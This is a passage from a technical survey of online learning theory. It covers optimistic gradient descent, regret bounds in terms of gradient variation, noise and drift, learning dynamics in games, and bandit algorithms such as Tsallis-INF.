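The second and third parts compare the result of a gradient step with another permitted point. If a is the permitted point nearest to c − ηv, then every permitted point d satisfies

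(a − d)·v ≤ (‖d − c‖² − ‖d − a‖² − ‖a − c‖²)/(2η)

Applying this to both steps and adding the results, the terms in ‖yₜ₊₁ − yₜ‖² cancel. The terms in ‖u − yₜ‖² telescope over the rounds and contribute at most D²/(2η). This leaves

Regret ≤ D²/(2η) + Σₜ ‖gₜ − mₜ‖ ‖xₜ − yₜ₊₁‖ − (1/(2η)) Σₜ (‖xₜ − yₜ₊₁‖² + ‖xₜ − yₜ‖²)

Each product in the first sum is at most η‖gₜ − mₜ‖²/2 + ‖xₜ − yₜ₊₁‖²/(2η), and a negative term cancels the second half of that. The regret is therefore at most D²/(2η) + ηQ_guess/2, and the best step size gives

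Regret ≤ D√Q_guess

If every guess is zero and every gradient has length G, the bound is the familiar DG√T. The best step size depends on Q_guess, but the learner can instead set it from the guess errors so far. With that step size, Rakhlin and Sridharan's bound is about 2.5·D(√Q_guess + 1).

### From guess error to gradient variation

When the losses are not linear, a sequence can have small gradient variation and still be hard to guess. The last gradient, ∇fₜ₋₁(xₜ₋₁), may be a poor guess because the function has changed or because the learner has moved. Smoothness limits the effect of the learner's movement:

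‖gₜ − gₜ₋₁‖² ≤ 2‖∇fₜ(xₜ) − ∇fₜ₋₁(xₜ)‖² + 2s²‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖²

Summing over the rounds, with a guess of zero in the first, bounds Q_guess by G² + 2Q_step plus 2s² times the learner's total squared movement. That movement could be large, but the proof above has negative terms to spare. Using only half of the first negative term to cancel the products gives

Regret ≤ D²/(2η) + ηQ_guess − (1/(8η)) Σₜ ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖²

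If η is at most 1/(4s), the negative term is at least as large as the movement's contribution to ηQ_guess. The movement drops out, and choosing the best permitted η gives

Regret ≤ 2sD² + D√(4Q_step + 2G²)

So a learner that moves a lot makes its own guesses worse, but the same movement lowers its regret bound by enough to offset the error. If all the losses are the same function, Q_step is zero and the bound is constant.

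### A rotating loss and a useless guess

The rotating sequence in the table shows the effect on actual regret. The learner picks points in the unit disc, starting at the centre. After 100 full turns the loss vectors add up to zero, so every fixed point has a total loss of zero and the learner's regret equals its own total loss.

Ordinary gradient descent with the worst-case step size, η = D/(G√T) = 0.02, never reaches the edge of the disc here. Its point is always −η times the sum of the past loss vectors, and a short calculation gives a total loss of ηT/2, or 100. The optimistic version goes a further η against the last loss vector. This lowers its loss by η cos ω in every round after the first, where ω is the angle between successive vectors. Its regret is therefore

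Regret ≈ ηT(½ − cos ω)

or about −100. The regret bound with the best step size, D√Q_guess, is about 13, compared with 200 for DG√T.

Faster rotation makes the last loss a worse guess for the next one. Optimism stops producing negative regret when the rotation reaches one turn every six rounds (cos ω = ½). At one turn every two rounds, each loss vector is the opposite of the last, so the guess is as wrong as it can be. Q_guess is then about 4T, and the best step size for the regret bound is 0.01, which gives a bound of 400. With this step size, the optimistic learner has regret 150, compared with 100 for ordinary gradient descent with its own worst-case step size.

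Rakhlin and Sridharan point out that a guess no longer than G is never off by more than 2G, so the worst-case bound at most doubles. If a fair coin toss decides whether each loss vector is a fixed vector or its opposite, Q_guess averages about 2T and the bound rises only from 200 to 283. On the alternating sequence, guessing that each loss will match the one two rounds earlier reduces the bound to 2.8. Rakhlin and Sridharan also show how to learn which of several guessing rules works best, so the learner doesn't have to choose one in advance. Orabona notes that another online learning algorithm can supply the guess.

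### Two learners in a zero-sum game

In a repeated game, a player's losses change only because the other players change what they do. If all the players use algorithms that change their strategies slowly, each faces a predictable sequence of losses.

In a zero-sum game with a payoff matrix A whose entries lie between −1 and 1, the first player chooses a probability vector x over K actions and the second chooses a probability vector y over its own K actions. The first loses x·Ay and the second gains the same amount. After each round, each player sees the expected payoff of each of its own actions.

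Both players use Optimistic Hedge, which counts the last loss twice:

wₜ(k) ∝ exp(−η(Lₜ₋₁(k) + ℓₜ₋₁(k)))

The analysis of optimistic gradient descent carries over, with distances between probability vectors measured as the sum of the absolute differences, ‖·‖₁. The first player's expected losses change by at most ‖yₜ − yₜ₋₁‖₁ from one round to the next. With η = ½, its regret is therefore at most

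2 ln K + ½ + ½ Σₜ ‖yₜ − yₜ₋₁‖₁² − ½ Σₜ ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖₁²

The second player's bound is the same with x and y exchanged. Adding the two cancels all the movement terms, and

Sum of the two regrets ≤ 4 ln K + 1

for any number of rounds. For ten actions each, this is 10.2.

The sum of regrets also measures the distance from equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching. Let x̄ and ȳ be the players' average strategies. What one player actually loses, the other gains, so these amounts cancel when the regrets are added:

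Sum of the two regrets = T (max_y x̄·Ay − min_x x·Aȳ)

Neither player can gain more than the difference in brackets by switching away from its average strategy. After 10,000 rounds with ten actions each, this difference is at most 0.001. Ordinary Hedge's worst-case bound guarantees the same accuracy only after about 18 million rounds, because its error falls like 1/√T rather than 1/T.

The identity also shows that the sum of regrets is never negative. With slightly lower learning rates, the combined bound keeps a negative movement term. Since the sum cannot fall below zero, total movement is bounded, and so is each player's own regret.

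These results date from 2013, and the bound on the sum is now known to be nearly exact. *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge* (Tsuchiya, 2025) proves that for these learning rates the sum can approach 4 ln K, or 9.2 in the example. The bound improves if the players have different numbers of actions and each knows how many the other has. If one player has 2 actions and the other has a million, it falls from 30 to about 14.

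With the adaptive step size, Rakhlin and Sridharan's version has regret of order ln(KT)(√Q_step + 1) whatever the opponent does. Its regret is therefore at most of order √T ln(KT), and is smaller against any opponent who changes strategy slowly.

### Games with more players or other payoffs

Outside zero-sum games, the sum of regrets can be negative, so one player's very negative regret can offset another's large positive regret. Low individual regret also guarantees less than in zero-sum games. Average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over joint actions in which no player can gain by committing in advance to one fixed action. The error is the largest regret of any player, divided by T.

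For N players with K actions each, Syrgkanis and colleagues proved in 2015 that every player's regret is of order T^(1/4). Later work reduced this to powers of ln T. In August 2026, *Constant Individual Regret in General Games* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) and, independently, *Constant regret in general games via higher-order optimism* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) settled an open question by proving that regret can be constant. Both algorithms predict the next loss by extrapolating from many past rounds instead of repeating the last loss. A naive extrapolation of order N can amplify oscillations by a factor of 2^N, which Liu and colleagues prevent by smoothing past payoffs with moving averages.

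Two later papers showed that higher-order extrapolation is unnecessary. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) uses only the last round's payoffs, but multiplies each action's weight by a factor based on them instead of adding them to the running total. *Cautiously Adaptive Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (Ha and Luo, 2026) keeps Optimistic Hedge but lowers a player's learning rate when that player's regret is far below zero, which makes the other players' losses easier to predict.

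| Algorithm | Order of each player's regret |
|---|---|
| Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2015 | √N ln K · T^(1/4) |
| Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, 2021 | N ln K (ln T)⁴ |
| Liu and colleagues, August 2026 | N²¹ (ln K)⁴ |
| Abbadi and colleagues, September 2026 | N³ (ln K)² |
| Soleymani and Piliouras, September 2026 | √N ln K |
| Ha and Luo, November 2026 | √N ln K |

The constants are still large. For three players with ten actions each, Soleymani and Piliouras's bound of 96√N(2 + ln K) is about 715, and Hedge's worst-case bound is lower than that for the first 445,000 rounds. Ha and Luo's bound of 5,120√N ln K is about 20,000 in the same game. Protection against arbitrary opponents adds 21√(T(2 + ln K)) to Soleymani and Piliouras's bound. At T = 10,000, the total is about 5,100, compared with 107 for Hedge.

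Optimistic Hedge with a fixed learning rate is simpler than any of these. For two players, Dagan, Eisen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* that a rate proportional to 1/K keeps each player's regret at order K ln K, however many rounds they play. For more players, Ha (2026) proved a bound of order √N ln K ln T in *A Logarithmic Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*. A second paper by Ha, *A Horizon-Independent Regret Bound for Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026), removes the ln T factor, but its proof gives no formula for how the constant depends on N and K.

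Dagan and colleagues show that this constant can be very large. For any fixed learning rate below some absolute constant and any large enough K, there is a three-player game in which one player's regret is exponential in K. That regret grows in proportion to T unless the learning rate is exponentially small in K.

The cause is the factor ½ − cos ω from the rotating example, which Dagan and colleagues find for small periodic changes in a player's losses. In their game, two players fall into a cycle that repeats every four rounds, faster than the six-round limit, and a third player who faces the resulting losses accumulates regret at a constant rate. A low learning rate directly produces only slow oscillations, so the construction chains together blocks of eight actions, each oscillating twice as fast as the one before. Lower learning rates need more blocks, so the game must have many actions.

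### Unbounded domains and unknown curvature

The bound in terms of Q_step assumes a set of diameter D. If the set is unbounded, Q_step may be infinite. For example, the gradients of two squared-error losses with different feature vectors move further and further apart as the coefficients grow.

Zhao, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Variation Regret Bounds for Unconstrained Online Learning*, measure the variation only at the point u with which they compare the learner:

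V(u) = Σₜ ‖∇fₜ(u) − ∇fₜ₋₁(u)‖²

They show that any algorithm whose linearised regret is at most A + B√Q_guess also has a bound in V(u), if it uses the last gradient as its guess and the losses are convex and smooth everywhere. The proof doesn't need the learner's movement. It applies the inequality behind Gao and colleagues' bound at the point u, then follows the same steps as their proof, and gives

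Regret ≤ A + B√(G² + V(u)) + 2sB²

At the best fixed point x*, V(x*) is at most 4G*, which is at most 8sL* when the losses are nonnegative. A gradient-variation bound of this kind therefore implies a small-loss bound, up to constants.

Combining this result with a suitable optimistic algorithm gives regret of order

‖u‖√V(u) + s‖u‖² + G⁴

up to logarithmic factors, for every u. The learner needs to know none of ‖u‖, G and s, and each update takes time proportional to the dimension. A slower version replaces G⁴ with G². The best earlier result without knowledge of G, from 2025, had ‖u‖² in front of the square root, which makes the leading term ten times larger for a comparison point at distance 10.

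Curvature allows still lower regret, but until recently no algorithm could exploit both curvature and gradient variation without knowing the type of loss. MetaGrad adapts to unknown curvature, but its bounds depend on T. *Adaptivity and Universality* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced UniGrad, which has regret of order (1/μ) ln Q_step for strongly convex losses, (d/α) ln Q_step for exp-concave losses and √Q_step for other smooth convex losses. Replacing T with Q_step matters most in the last case, because for curved losses it only changes the quantity inside a logarithm.

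UniGrad runs a number of learners proportional to ln T, each suited to a different type or amount of curvature. Another algorithm weights them, and it also needs a guess. For an earlier version, Yan, Zhao and Zhou (*Universal Online Learning with Gradient Variations*, 2023) found that the last gradient doesn't work as this guess when losses are exp-concave. They instead guess that the overall learner's linearised regret against each individual learner will be the same as in the last round. The squared changes in this regret add up to at most about four times the sum of its squares, and exp-concavity gives a negative term large enough to cancel that sum.

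UniGrad comes in two forms. The proof for the first works through movement and keeps the negative movement term that the argument for games requires, but it raises the convex bound to √(Q_step ln Q_step). The proof for the second uses the inequality at the comparison point and gives √Q_step, but it loses that term. Each form has a refinement that needs only one gradient per round. The same bounds apply to losses drawn from changing distributions, a setting that *Optimistic Online Mirror Descent for Bridging Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization* (2023) treats with the optimistic update.

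## When losses are random but their distribution drifts

Many sequences are both noisy and changing. Suppose a program identifies animals in photographs from a nature reserve. Each photograph shows a random animal, and the mix of species shifts with the seasons. Even if the mix shifts slowly, the gradient variation is large because two successive photographs may produce very different gradients. A better measure would separate the noise in each loss from changes in the underlying distribution.

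Sachs, van Erven and colleagues (2022), in *Between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization*, do this with a model called the stochastically extended adversary. In each round the learner picks a point xₜ, the adversary picks a probability distribution over convex loss functions, and a random draw from that distribution produces fₜ. The adversary may take all earlier draws and choices into account. Write Fₜ for the average of the loss functions under the distribution in round t. Two sums measure the difficulty:

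- Q_noise = E[Σₜ maxₓ E‖∇fₜ(x) − ∇Fₜ(x)‖²], where the inner expectation is over the draw of fₜ. This is the cumulative stochastic variance.
- Q_drift = E[Σₜ maxₓ ‖∇Fₜ(x) − ∇Fₜ₋₁(x)‖²], summed from the second round onwards. This is the cumulative adversarial variation.

Several familiar settings are special cases. In the table, σ² is the variance of a single draw.

| Setting | What the adversary does | Q_noise | Q_drift |
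|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | Picks the same distribution in every round | Tσ² | 0 |
| Ordinary online convex optimisation | Puts all the probability on one loss function | 0 | Q_step |
| Slow drift | Shifts the mean gradient by a small distance δ in every round | Tσ² | Tδ² |
| Random order | Fixes T losses, which then appear in random order | Tσ², up to a logarithmic factor | at most 8G² |

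A fixed distribution that an adversary corrupts in some rounds also fits the model.

Because Q_drift is a sum of squares, a gradual change adds much less to it than a sudden change of the same size. A shift of length 1 in a single round adds 1, but the same shift spread evenly over 100 rounds adds 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. Squaring also explains the last row of the table. When m losses remain, removing one changes the average gradient of the rest by at most 2G/m, and the sum of the squares of these changes stays bounded however long the game lasts.

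### Why the older measures are too large

A single change of distribution adds to Q_mean, the variance around the overall mean, in every round, as it did when the loss vector switched to its opposite halfway through the game. The same change adds to Q_drift only once.

Gradient variation, Q_step, has a different defect: it can be large even when the noise is small and the distribution never changes. Sachs and colleagues show this with an example in which the learner picks a point x in the unit ball in d dimensions, and the loss in each round is x(i)²/2 for a randomly chosen coordinate i. At any fixed x, the squared gradient length averages ‖x‖²/d, so with d = 100 the noise variance is at most 0.01 per round. But Q_step takes the maximum over x after both losses are known, so it measures the gap at the point where their gradients differ most. That maximum is 1 whenever successive rounds draw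 different coordinates. Over 10,000 rounds, Q_noise is at most 100 and Q_drift is zero, while Q_step is about 9,900 on average.

### From noise and drift to a regret bound

An optimistic learner that uses the last gradient as its guess suits this setting, because the guess is wrong only by noise, drift and the effect of the learner's own movement. As before, let gₜ = ∇fₜ(xₜ). The error splits into four parts:

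gₜ − gₜ₋₁ = (gₜ − ∇Fₜ(xₜ)) + (∇Fₜ(xₜ) − ∇Fₜ(xₜ₋₁)) + (∇Fₜ(xₜ₋₁) − ∇Fₜ₋₁(xₜ₋₁)) + (∇Fₜ₋₁(xₜ₋₁) − gₜ₋₁)

The first and last parts are the noise in the two draws, the second comes from the learner's movement, and the third is drift. The squared length of the whole is at most four times the sum of the four squared lengths. If every Fₜ is s-smooth, the second part is no longer than s‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖. The learner fixes xₜ before the draw of fₜ, so the expected squared noise at xₜ is at most the maximum in the definition of Q_noise. Summing over the rounds, the expected value of Q_guess is at most

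G² + 8Q_noise + 4Q_drift + 4s² E[Σₜ ‖xₜ − xₜ₋₁‖²]

The negative movement term in the optimistic regret bound cancels the last term here, as it did for gradient variation, provided that the step size is at most 1/(4√2·s). The best permitted step size then gives

Expected regret ≤ 2√2·sD² + D√(16Q_noise + 8Q_drift + 2G²)

This step size depends on Q_noise and Q_drift. Sachs and colleagues instead calculate the step size from the guess errors so far, and their bound has leading terms 6D√Q_noise + 4.2D√Q_drift. Their algorithm's regret is also guaranteed to be at most of order DG√T when the average losses are not smooth.

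For a fixed distribution, the bound is of order Dσ√T + sD² + DG. A learner that knew the distribution was fixed could run accelerated stochastic gradient descent, a fast method for random convex losses, from scratch in every round. The known guarantees for that method add up to order Dσ√T + sD², so not knowing that the distribution is fixed adds only the small DG term to the bound.

Suppose a game lasts 10,000 rounds, with noise variance 0.01 per round and ten rounds in which the mean gradient shifts by a distance of 1. Then Q_noise = 100 and Q_drift = 10. Ignoring constants, the regret is √100 + √10, or about 13, compared with √T = 100.

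The constants cancel much of this gain. With D = G = s = 1 and T = 10,000, the bound for the best fixed step size is 44, and the explicit bound of Sachs and colleagues is about 83 at best, while DG√T is 100. Over a million rounds with the same noise and still only ten shifts, the three figures are 403, 623 and 1,000. The shifts hardly matter by then, but the noise term grows like √T, so with steady noise of this size the guarantee is lower than DG√T only by a constant factor.

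### The lower bound

No algorithm can improve the order of this bound in general. For any learner and any levels of noise and drift, Sachs and colleagues construct distributions that have at least those levels and give the learner expected regret of order D(√Q_noise + √Q_drift). In each round, a coin toss decides which of two hard sequences supplies the loss.

The first sequence consists of independent draws from one distribution. If a learner's regret on it were of lower order than Dσ√T, the average of the learner's points would have a smaller expected loss than known lower bounds for random convex optimisation allow. In the second sequence, the loss is zero in even rounds and has a slope of order G with a random sign in odd rounds. The gradient therefore changes by order G every round, so Q_drift is of order G²T. The fair-coin argument gives regret of order DG√T. If the adversary tosses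 the coin before it picks the distribution, this randomness counts as drift rather than noise.

### Losses with curvature

Let σ²_max be the largest noise variance in any round and δ²_max the largest squared drift. If every Fₜ is μ-strongly convex and the learner knows μ, Sachs and colleagues obtain expected regret of about

(8σ²_max + 4δ²_max)(ln T)/μ + (4s²D²/μ) ln(1 + 16s/μ)

A single large shift makes δ²_max large for the whole game. In the example with ten unit shifts, the first term is about 38/μ. Before the proof replaces each round's drift with the maximum, it gives a sharper bound. The learner's steps shrink like 1/t, so the squared drift in round t is weighted by 1/t. If the shifts come every 1,000 rounds, they contribute 0.012/μ to this bound, and the noise contributes about 0.8/μ.

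The second term does not grow with T, but it can be large. For D = s = μ = 1 it is 11.3, while ordinary online gradient descent guarantees regret of at most 5.1 over 10,000 rounds when G = 1. With these values, even the sharper bound is better than the ordinary guarantee only after more than 100 billion rounds.

Chen and four co-authors improved the logarithm in *Optimistic Online Mirror Descent for Bridging Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization*. Their bound is of order

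((σ²_max + δ²_max)/μ) ln((Q_noise + Q_drift)/(σ²_max + δ²_max))

plus terms that do not grow with T. The ratio inside the logarithm is roughly the number of rounds that are as difficult as the worst one. It is about 109 in the example, which halves the logarithm from 9.2 to 4.7. If there is no noise and the loss function changes only once, the regret is bounded by a constant, whereas the bound based on ln T keeps growing. This does not contradict a lower bound of order (σ²_max + δ²_max)(ln T)/μ that Sachs and colleagues proved, because that result concerns the worst case, where the ratio is of order T.

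Chen and colleagues also gave the first bound for exp-concave losses in this model, of order (d/α) ln(Q_noise + Q_drift). The bound requires every drawn loss to be α-exp-concave, although the average of such losses may not be. Less noise lowers only the logarithm, not the factor d/α.

### When the best choice moves

Regret against a fixed point may be uninformative when the distribution drifts a long way. If no single classifier works well in both summer and winter, a learner can match the best one over the whole year and still predict poorly. Dynamic regret instead compares the learner with a sequence of points u₁, …, u_T, and its bounds depend on the total distance P between consecutive points.

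For smooth convex losses, Chen and colleagues obtain expected dynamic regret of order

P + √(1 + P) (√Q_noise + √Q_drift)

The comparison points may depend on the distributions but not on the individual draws. If the best point moves by 1 at each of the ten shifts in the example, P is 10 and the bound is about 54, ignoring constants. The corresponding worst-case bound, √(T(1 + P)), is 332.

Sachs, Hadiji and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerated Rates between Stochastic and Adversarial Online Convex Optimization*, consider a learner that must follow the minimiser of Fₜ from round to round. They show that, under mild extra assumptions, the learner's dynamic regret grows more slowly than T if the average drift per round falls at least as fast as some negative power of T.

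### Doing without prior knowledge

The original algorithm for convex losses must be given D, and the lower-order terms in its bound are smallest if it is also given G and s. With a guess s₀ in place of s, the bound has an extra term of order (s₀ + s²/s₀)D². Strongly convex losses require a different algorithm and the value of μ. Three later papers each removed a different part of these requirements.

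In October 2025, Wang, Barik and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-free Algorithms for the Stochastically Extended Adversarial Model*, dealt with an unknown and possibly infinite domain. They run about ln T learners, confined to balls of radius 2, 4, 8 and so on, and combine their choices with two further layers of weights. If G is known, the regret against any point u is of order

‖u‖² + ‖u‖(√Q_noise + √Q_drift)

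up to logarithmic factors. If G is unknown as well, their bound has ‖u‖² in front of the square roots, an added ‖u‖⁴, and a term that grows with the square root of the summed lengths of the largest average gradients. This last term can cancel the benefit of the model. If the average gradient has length 1 somewhere in the domain in every round, the term is at least of order √T, even with no noise or drift at all.

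In 2023, Sachs, Hadiji and colleagues partly solved the problem of unknown curvature by combining learners with different step sizes. Their regret for convex losses was of order √(T ln T), or about 303 in the example, so it no longer improved when noise and drift were low. In November 2025, Zhao, Yan and colleagues showed that the regret of UniGrad, their algorithm for unknown curvature, does improve in that case. One version achieves the same order of regret as Chen and colleagues for convex, strongly convex and exp-concave losses, without being given the type of loss in advance. The algorithm has to run many learners at once, and it still requires a bounded domain and bounded gradients.

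In April 2026, Zhao, Jacobsen and colleagues applied their method for unbounded domains to this model. It still needs no knowledge of ‖u‖, G or s. The leading term of its expected regret becomes ‖u‖√(Q_noise(u) + Q_drift(u)), up to logarithmic factors, where both measures use only the gradients at u, which can make them far smaller. In linear regression where some u fits every target exactly, each loss has zero gradient at u, so both measures are zero however much the feature vectors vary. The new bound removes the extra factor of ‖u‖ and the ‖u‖⁴ term from the bound of Wang and colleagues, but adds G⁴. It also requires every drawn loss to be convex and smooth on the whole space, while the original analysis needs smoothness only for the averages. None of these algorithms handles both an unbounded domain and unknown curvature.

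### Smoothness and expected regret

The bounds in terms of Q_noise require smooth average losses because otherwise the last gradient can be a poor guess for the next one, even without noise or drift. For example, the slope of |x| jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so a learner that crosses zero guesses the wrong sign, however small its step.

For losses with such kinks, Chen and colleagues replace the gradient step with one that minimises the last loss function itself plus a penalty for moving. This usually takes more computation. The bound also uses a larger measure of noise, in which the maximum over x is taken after the loss is drawn. In the example with 100 random coordinates, that measure is 0.98 per round instead of 0.01.

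The convexity assumption determines which kind of regret the bounds cover. If every drawn loss is convex, Sachs and colleagues' argument holds for all comparison points at once, including the best point in hindsight. Chen and colleagues require only the averages to be convex. For example, the loss could be 3x² or −x² with equal probability, giving an average of x². Under this weaker assumption, the comparison point must not depend on the draws, so the bound covers pseudo-regret.

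Both kinds of bound limit the regret averaged over the random draws, and the regret in a single game may be higher. Wang and colleagues point out that the earlier analyses of this model bound only expected regret. They leave open whether parameter-free algorithms can have high-probability bounds that depend on noise and drift in the same way.

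## When only the chosen action's loss is seen

In the expert setting, the learner can have constant regret on random losses because it also sees the losses of the actions it does not play. In the bandit setting, it learns about an action only by playing it. A clinic that gives each patient one of K treatments, for example, never finds out how that patient would have done on another. Each play of a worse action k adds its gap Δₖ to the pseudo-regret.

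Suppose the learner plays a worse action n times and then abandons it for good. If that action were instead slightly better than the apparent best one, the chance of equally bad results would be about exp(−2nΔ²), for losses of 0 or 1 with means near 1/2. The learner would then have abandoned the best action, and its regret would grow in proportion to T. For this risk to add little to the expected regret over T rounds, n must be about (ln T)/(2Δ²), and those plays add (ln T)/(2Δ) to the regret. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no algorithm with low regret on every such problem can do better in the limit of large T.

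Against an adversary, the best possible regret rises from order √(T ln K) to order √(KT). The learner observes each action T/K times on average, which is too few to identify an action that is better by about √(K/T) per round. Failing to play that action for T rounds adds about √(KT) to the regret.

For ten actions, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the limit for random losses is about 620, while follow the leader's pseudo-regret in the expert setting never exceeds 64. For adversarial losses, √(KT) is 3,162, compared with Hedge's bound of 1,073 in the expert setting.

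### The search for one algorithm

By 2002 there were separate algorithms for random and adversarial losses. UCB1 plays the action whose mean loss could plausibly be lowest, given its average so far and the number of times the learner has played it. Its regret on random losses is of order Σₖ (ln T)/Δₖ, summed over the worse actions, but against an adversary its regret can grow in proportion to T. Exp3 runs Hedge on estimated losses and has regret of order √(KT ln K) on any sequence, but the original version's regret is still of order √T when the losses are random.

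Bubeck and Slivkins (2012), in *The best of both worlds*, asked whether one algorithm could do nearly as well as both. Their answer, SAO, starts by assuming that the losses are random and keeps testing that assumption. With two actions, a simplified version works as follows:

1. It plays each action with probability 1/2 until their estimated average losses differ clearly, at some round τ.
2. It then plays the better action most of the time, and the other with probability τ/(2t) in round t.
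3. After each round, it checks that the estimated difference is still about as large as at round τ. It also checks that two ways of estimating each action's average loss agree, one from the plays alone and one that allows for the probability of each play.
4. If a check fails, it switches permanently to a version of Exp3.

On random losses, the worse action is played about (τ/2) ln(T/τ) more times. Since τ is of order (ln T)²/Δ², the regret is of order (ln T)³/Δ. The full algorithm lowers this to (ln T)²/Δ for a fixed number of actions. Its adversarial bound is √(KT) multiplied by (ln T)^(3/2) ln K. For ten actions and a million rounds, that factor is 118, so the bound is about 374,000 before any constant. Bubeck and Slivkins called the algorithm a proof of concept.

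Auer and Chiang (2016) refined the tests in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*. An algorithm with regret of order ln T plays worse actions so rarely that any single test is often wrong. Their algorithm, SAPO, therefore switches only after order ln T tests have failed. Both SAO and SAPO require T in advance.

Seldin and Slivkins took the opposite route in 2014 with EXP3++, which starts from Exp3 and adds a little exploration of each action based on its estimated gap. Those estimates are noisy. If the learner plays a worse action with the ideal probability of about 1/(Δ²t), the estimate of its loss in round t has variance of about Δ²t. After t rounds, the noise in the estimated difference between its total loss and the best action's is of order Δt, as large as the difference itself. The extra exploration needed to overcome this noise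 raised the regret to order (ln T)³, which Seldin and Lugosi reduced to (ln T)² in 2017.

In 2018 Wei and Luo replaced Hedge's penalty with the log-barrier −Σₖ ln w(k), which keeps every probability well away from zero. Their algorithm has regret of order ln T on random losses and a small-loss bound on all other losses, but its constants are very large.

| Algorithm | Random losses | Adversarial losses |
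|---|---|---|
| SAO, 2012 | K ln K (ln T)²/Δ | √(KT) (ln T)^(3/2) ln K |
| SAPO, 2016 | Σₖ (ln T)/Δₖ | √(KT ln T) |
| EXP3++, 2017 version | Σₖ (ln T)²/Δₖ | √(KT ln K) |
| Log-barrier, 2018 | K (ln T)/Δ | √(KL* ln T) |
| Tsallis-INF, 2018 | Σₖ (ln T)/Δₖ | √(KT) |

### Tsallis-INF

The last algorithm in the table, Tsallis-INF (Zimmert and Seldin, 2018), achieves the best possible order in both columns. It runs no tests, adds no exploration, and does not need T or the gaps as input. It is a version of follow the regularised leader defined by three design choices.

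The first choice is the loss estimate. If the learner plays action k with probability wₜ(k), the estimate is

ℓ̂ₜ(k) = ℓₜ(k)/wₜ(k) if the learner plays k, and 0 otherwise

The estimate's expected value is ℓₜ(k), because dividing by the probability makes up for the rounds in which the learner doesn't see the loss of action k. Let L̂ₜ₋₁(k) be the sum of the estimates for action k before round t.

The penalty is −Σₖ √w(k), and its strength grows like √t, which corresponds to a learning rate of 2/√t. In each round, the learner picks the probabilities that minimise

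Σₖ w(k) L̂ₜ₋₁(k) − 2√t Σₖ √w(k)

Setting the derivatives equal to one another gives

wₜ(k) = t/(L̂ₜ₋₁(k) − x)²

where x is the number below all the estimated totals that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A few steps of Newton's method find it.

An action's probability therefore falls with the inverse square of its estimated total loss, whereas under Hedge it falls exponentially. Suppose that after 10,000 rounds, one action's loss is lower than that of each of nine others by an average of 0.1 per round, or 1,000 in total. Each worse action then has a probability of about 0.008, close to the ideal 1/(Δ²t) = 0.01. Hedge with a learning rate of 1/√t would give each a probability of about 0.00005, so the learner would hardly ever check whether that action had improved.

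### A short proof of both bounds

The original proof uses convex conjugates. Lee and Orabona (2025), in *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Proof for Tsallis-INF without Fenchel Conjugates*, give a simpler one, with a penalty twice as strong and much larger constants. It shows that for any sequence of losses and any action k*

Regret against k* ≤ 16 Σₜ Σ_{k≠k*} E[√wₜ(k)]/√t

The bound has two sources. One is the strength of the penalty, 4√t, which grows by at most 4/√t per round. Each increase adds to the bound an amount proportional to Σₖ √wₜ(k) − 1, where the 1 is subtracted because the square roots sum to 1 for a learner that always plays k*. Since √wₜ(k*) is at most 1, this amount is at most 4/√t times the sum of √wₜ(k) over the other actions.

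The other source is the movement of the probabilities after each loss. Its cost is at most

(4/√t) Σₖ wₜ(k)^(3/2) ℓ̂ₜ(k)²

The estimate can be as large as 1/wₜ(k), but only with probability wₜ(k), so its expected square is at most 1/wₜ(k). Each term is therefore at most √wₜ(k) on average. For k*, this bound could be close to 1 in every round, which would make it impossible to prove regret of order ln T.

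Lee and Orabona remove that term by subtracting the same number from all the estimates in a round, which does not change the learner's choices. In rounds when the learner plays k*, they subtract the observed loss of k*. The term for k* then falls to at most 1 − wₜ(k*), which is the total probability of the other actions and so at most the sum of the square roots of those probabilities. The subtraction adds at most the same amount to the terms for the other actions. Together the three parts come to 12/√t times that sum, and the growing penalty raises the factor to 16/√t. The learner does not need to know k*, because the subtraction happens only in the proof.

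For the adversarial bound, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the sum of the K − 1 square roots to √(K−1). Since the sum of 1/√t is at most 2√T,

Expected regret ≤ 32√((K−1)T)

when the adversary fixes the losses in advance.

For random losses with a single best action k*, the pseudo-regret R also equals Σₜ Σₖ Δₖ E[wₜ(k)]. Writing R as 2R − R and applying the upper bound to 2R gives

R ≤ Σₜ Σ_{k≠k*} E[32√(wₜ(k)/t) − Δₖ wₜ(k)]

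This is a self-bounding argument, like the one for small losses. Whatever the value of wₜ(k), each bracket is at most 256/(Δₖt), because a√w − bw never exceeds a²/(4b). Summing over rounds,

R ≤ 256 Σ_{k≠k*} (1 + ln T)/Δₖ

The bracket is largest when wₜ(k) is 256/(Δₖ²t), which is the ideal exploration rate up to a constant. Higher probabilities would make the regret too large to satisfy the upper bound. The proof does not require showing that the estimated gaps are accurate, which was the main difficulty for EXP3++.

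These constants are far too large for practical use. For ten actions, a gap of 0.1 and a million rounds, the second bound is about 341,000, although playing a worse action in every round would add only 100,000. Zimmert and Seldin's own bounds are much smaller:

| Loss estimate | Random losses | Adversarial losses |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by the probability | 6,130 | 12,650 |
| Reduced variance | 5,427 | 7,722 |

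For the second row, the learner guesses that each loss is 1/2 and divides only the difference from that guess by the probability. The squared difference is at most a quarter of the largest possible squared loss, which allows twice the learning rate. This version's leading term for random losses, Σₖ (ln T)/Δₖ, is twice the Lai–Robbins limit when mean losses are near 1/2. But the bound also includes 28K ln T, which makes up most of the 5,427. With the simpler estimate, the bound for random losses falls below the adversarial one only after about 190,000 rounds.

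Later work has tightened the theorem for random losses in other ways. Masoudian and Seldin reduced the logarithm in 2021, and Ito, Tsuchiya and Honda replaced 1/Δₖ with σₖ²/Δₖ + 1 in 2022, where σₖ² is the variance of action k's loss. In 2023, Jin and colleagues allowed several actions to tie for best.

### Why the exponent is 1/2

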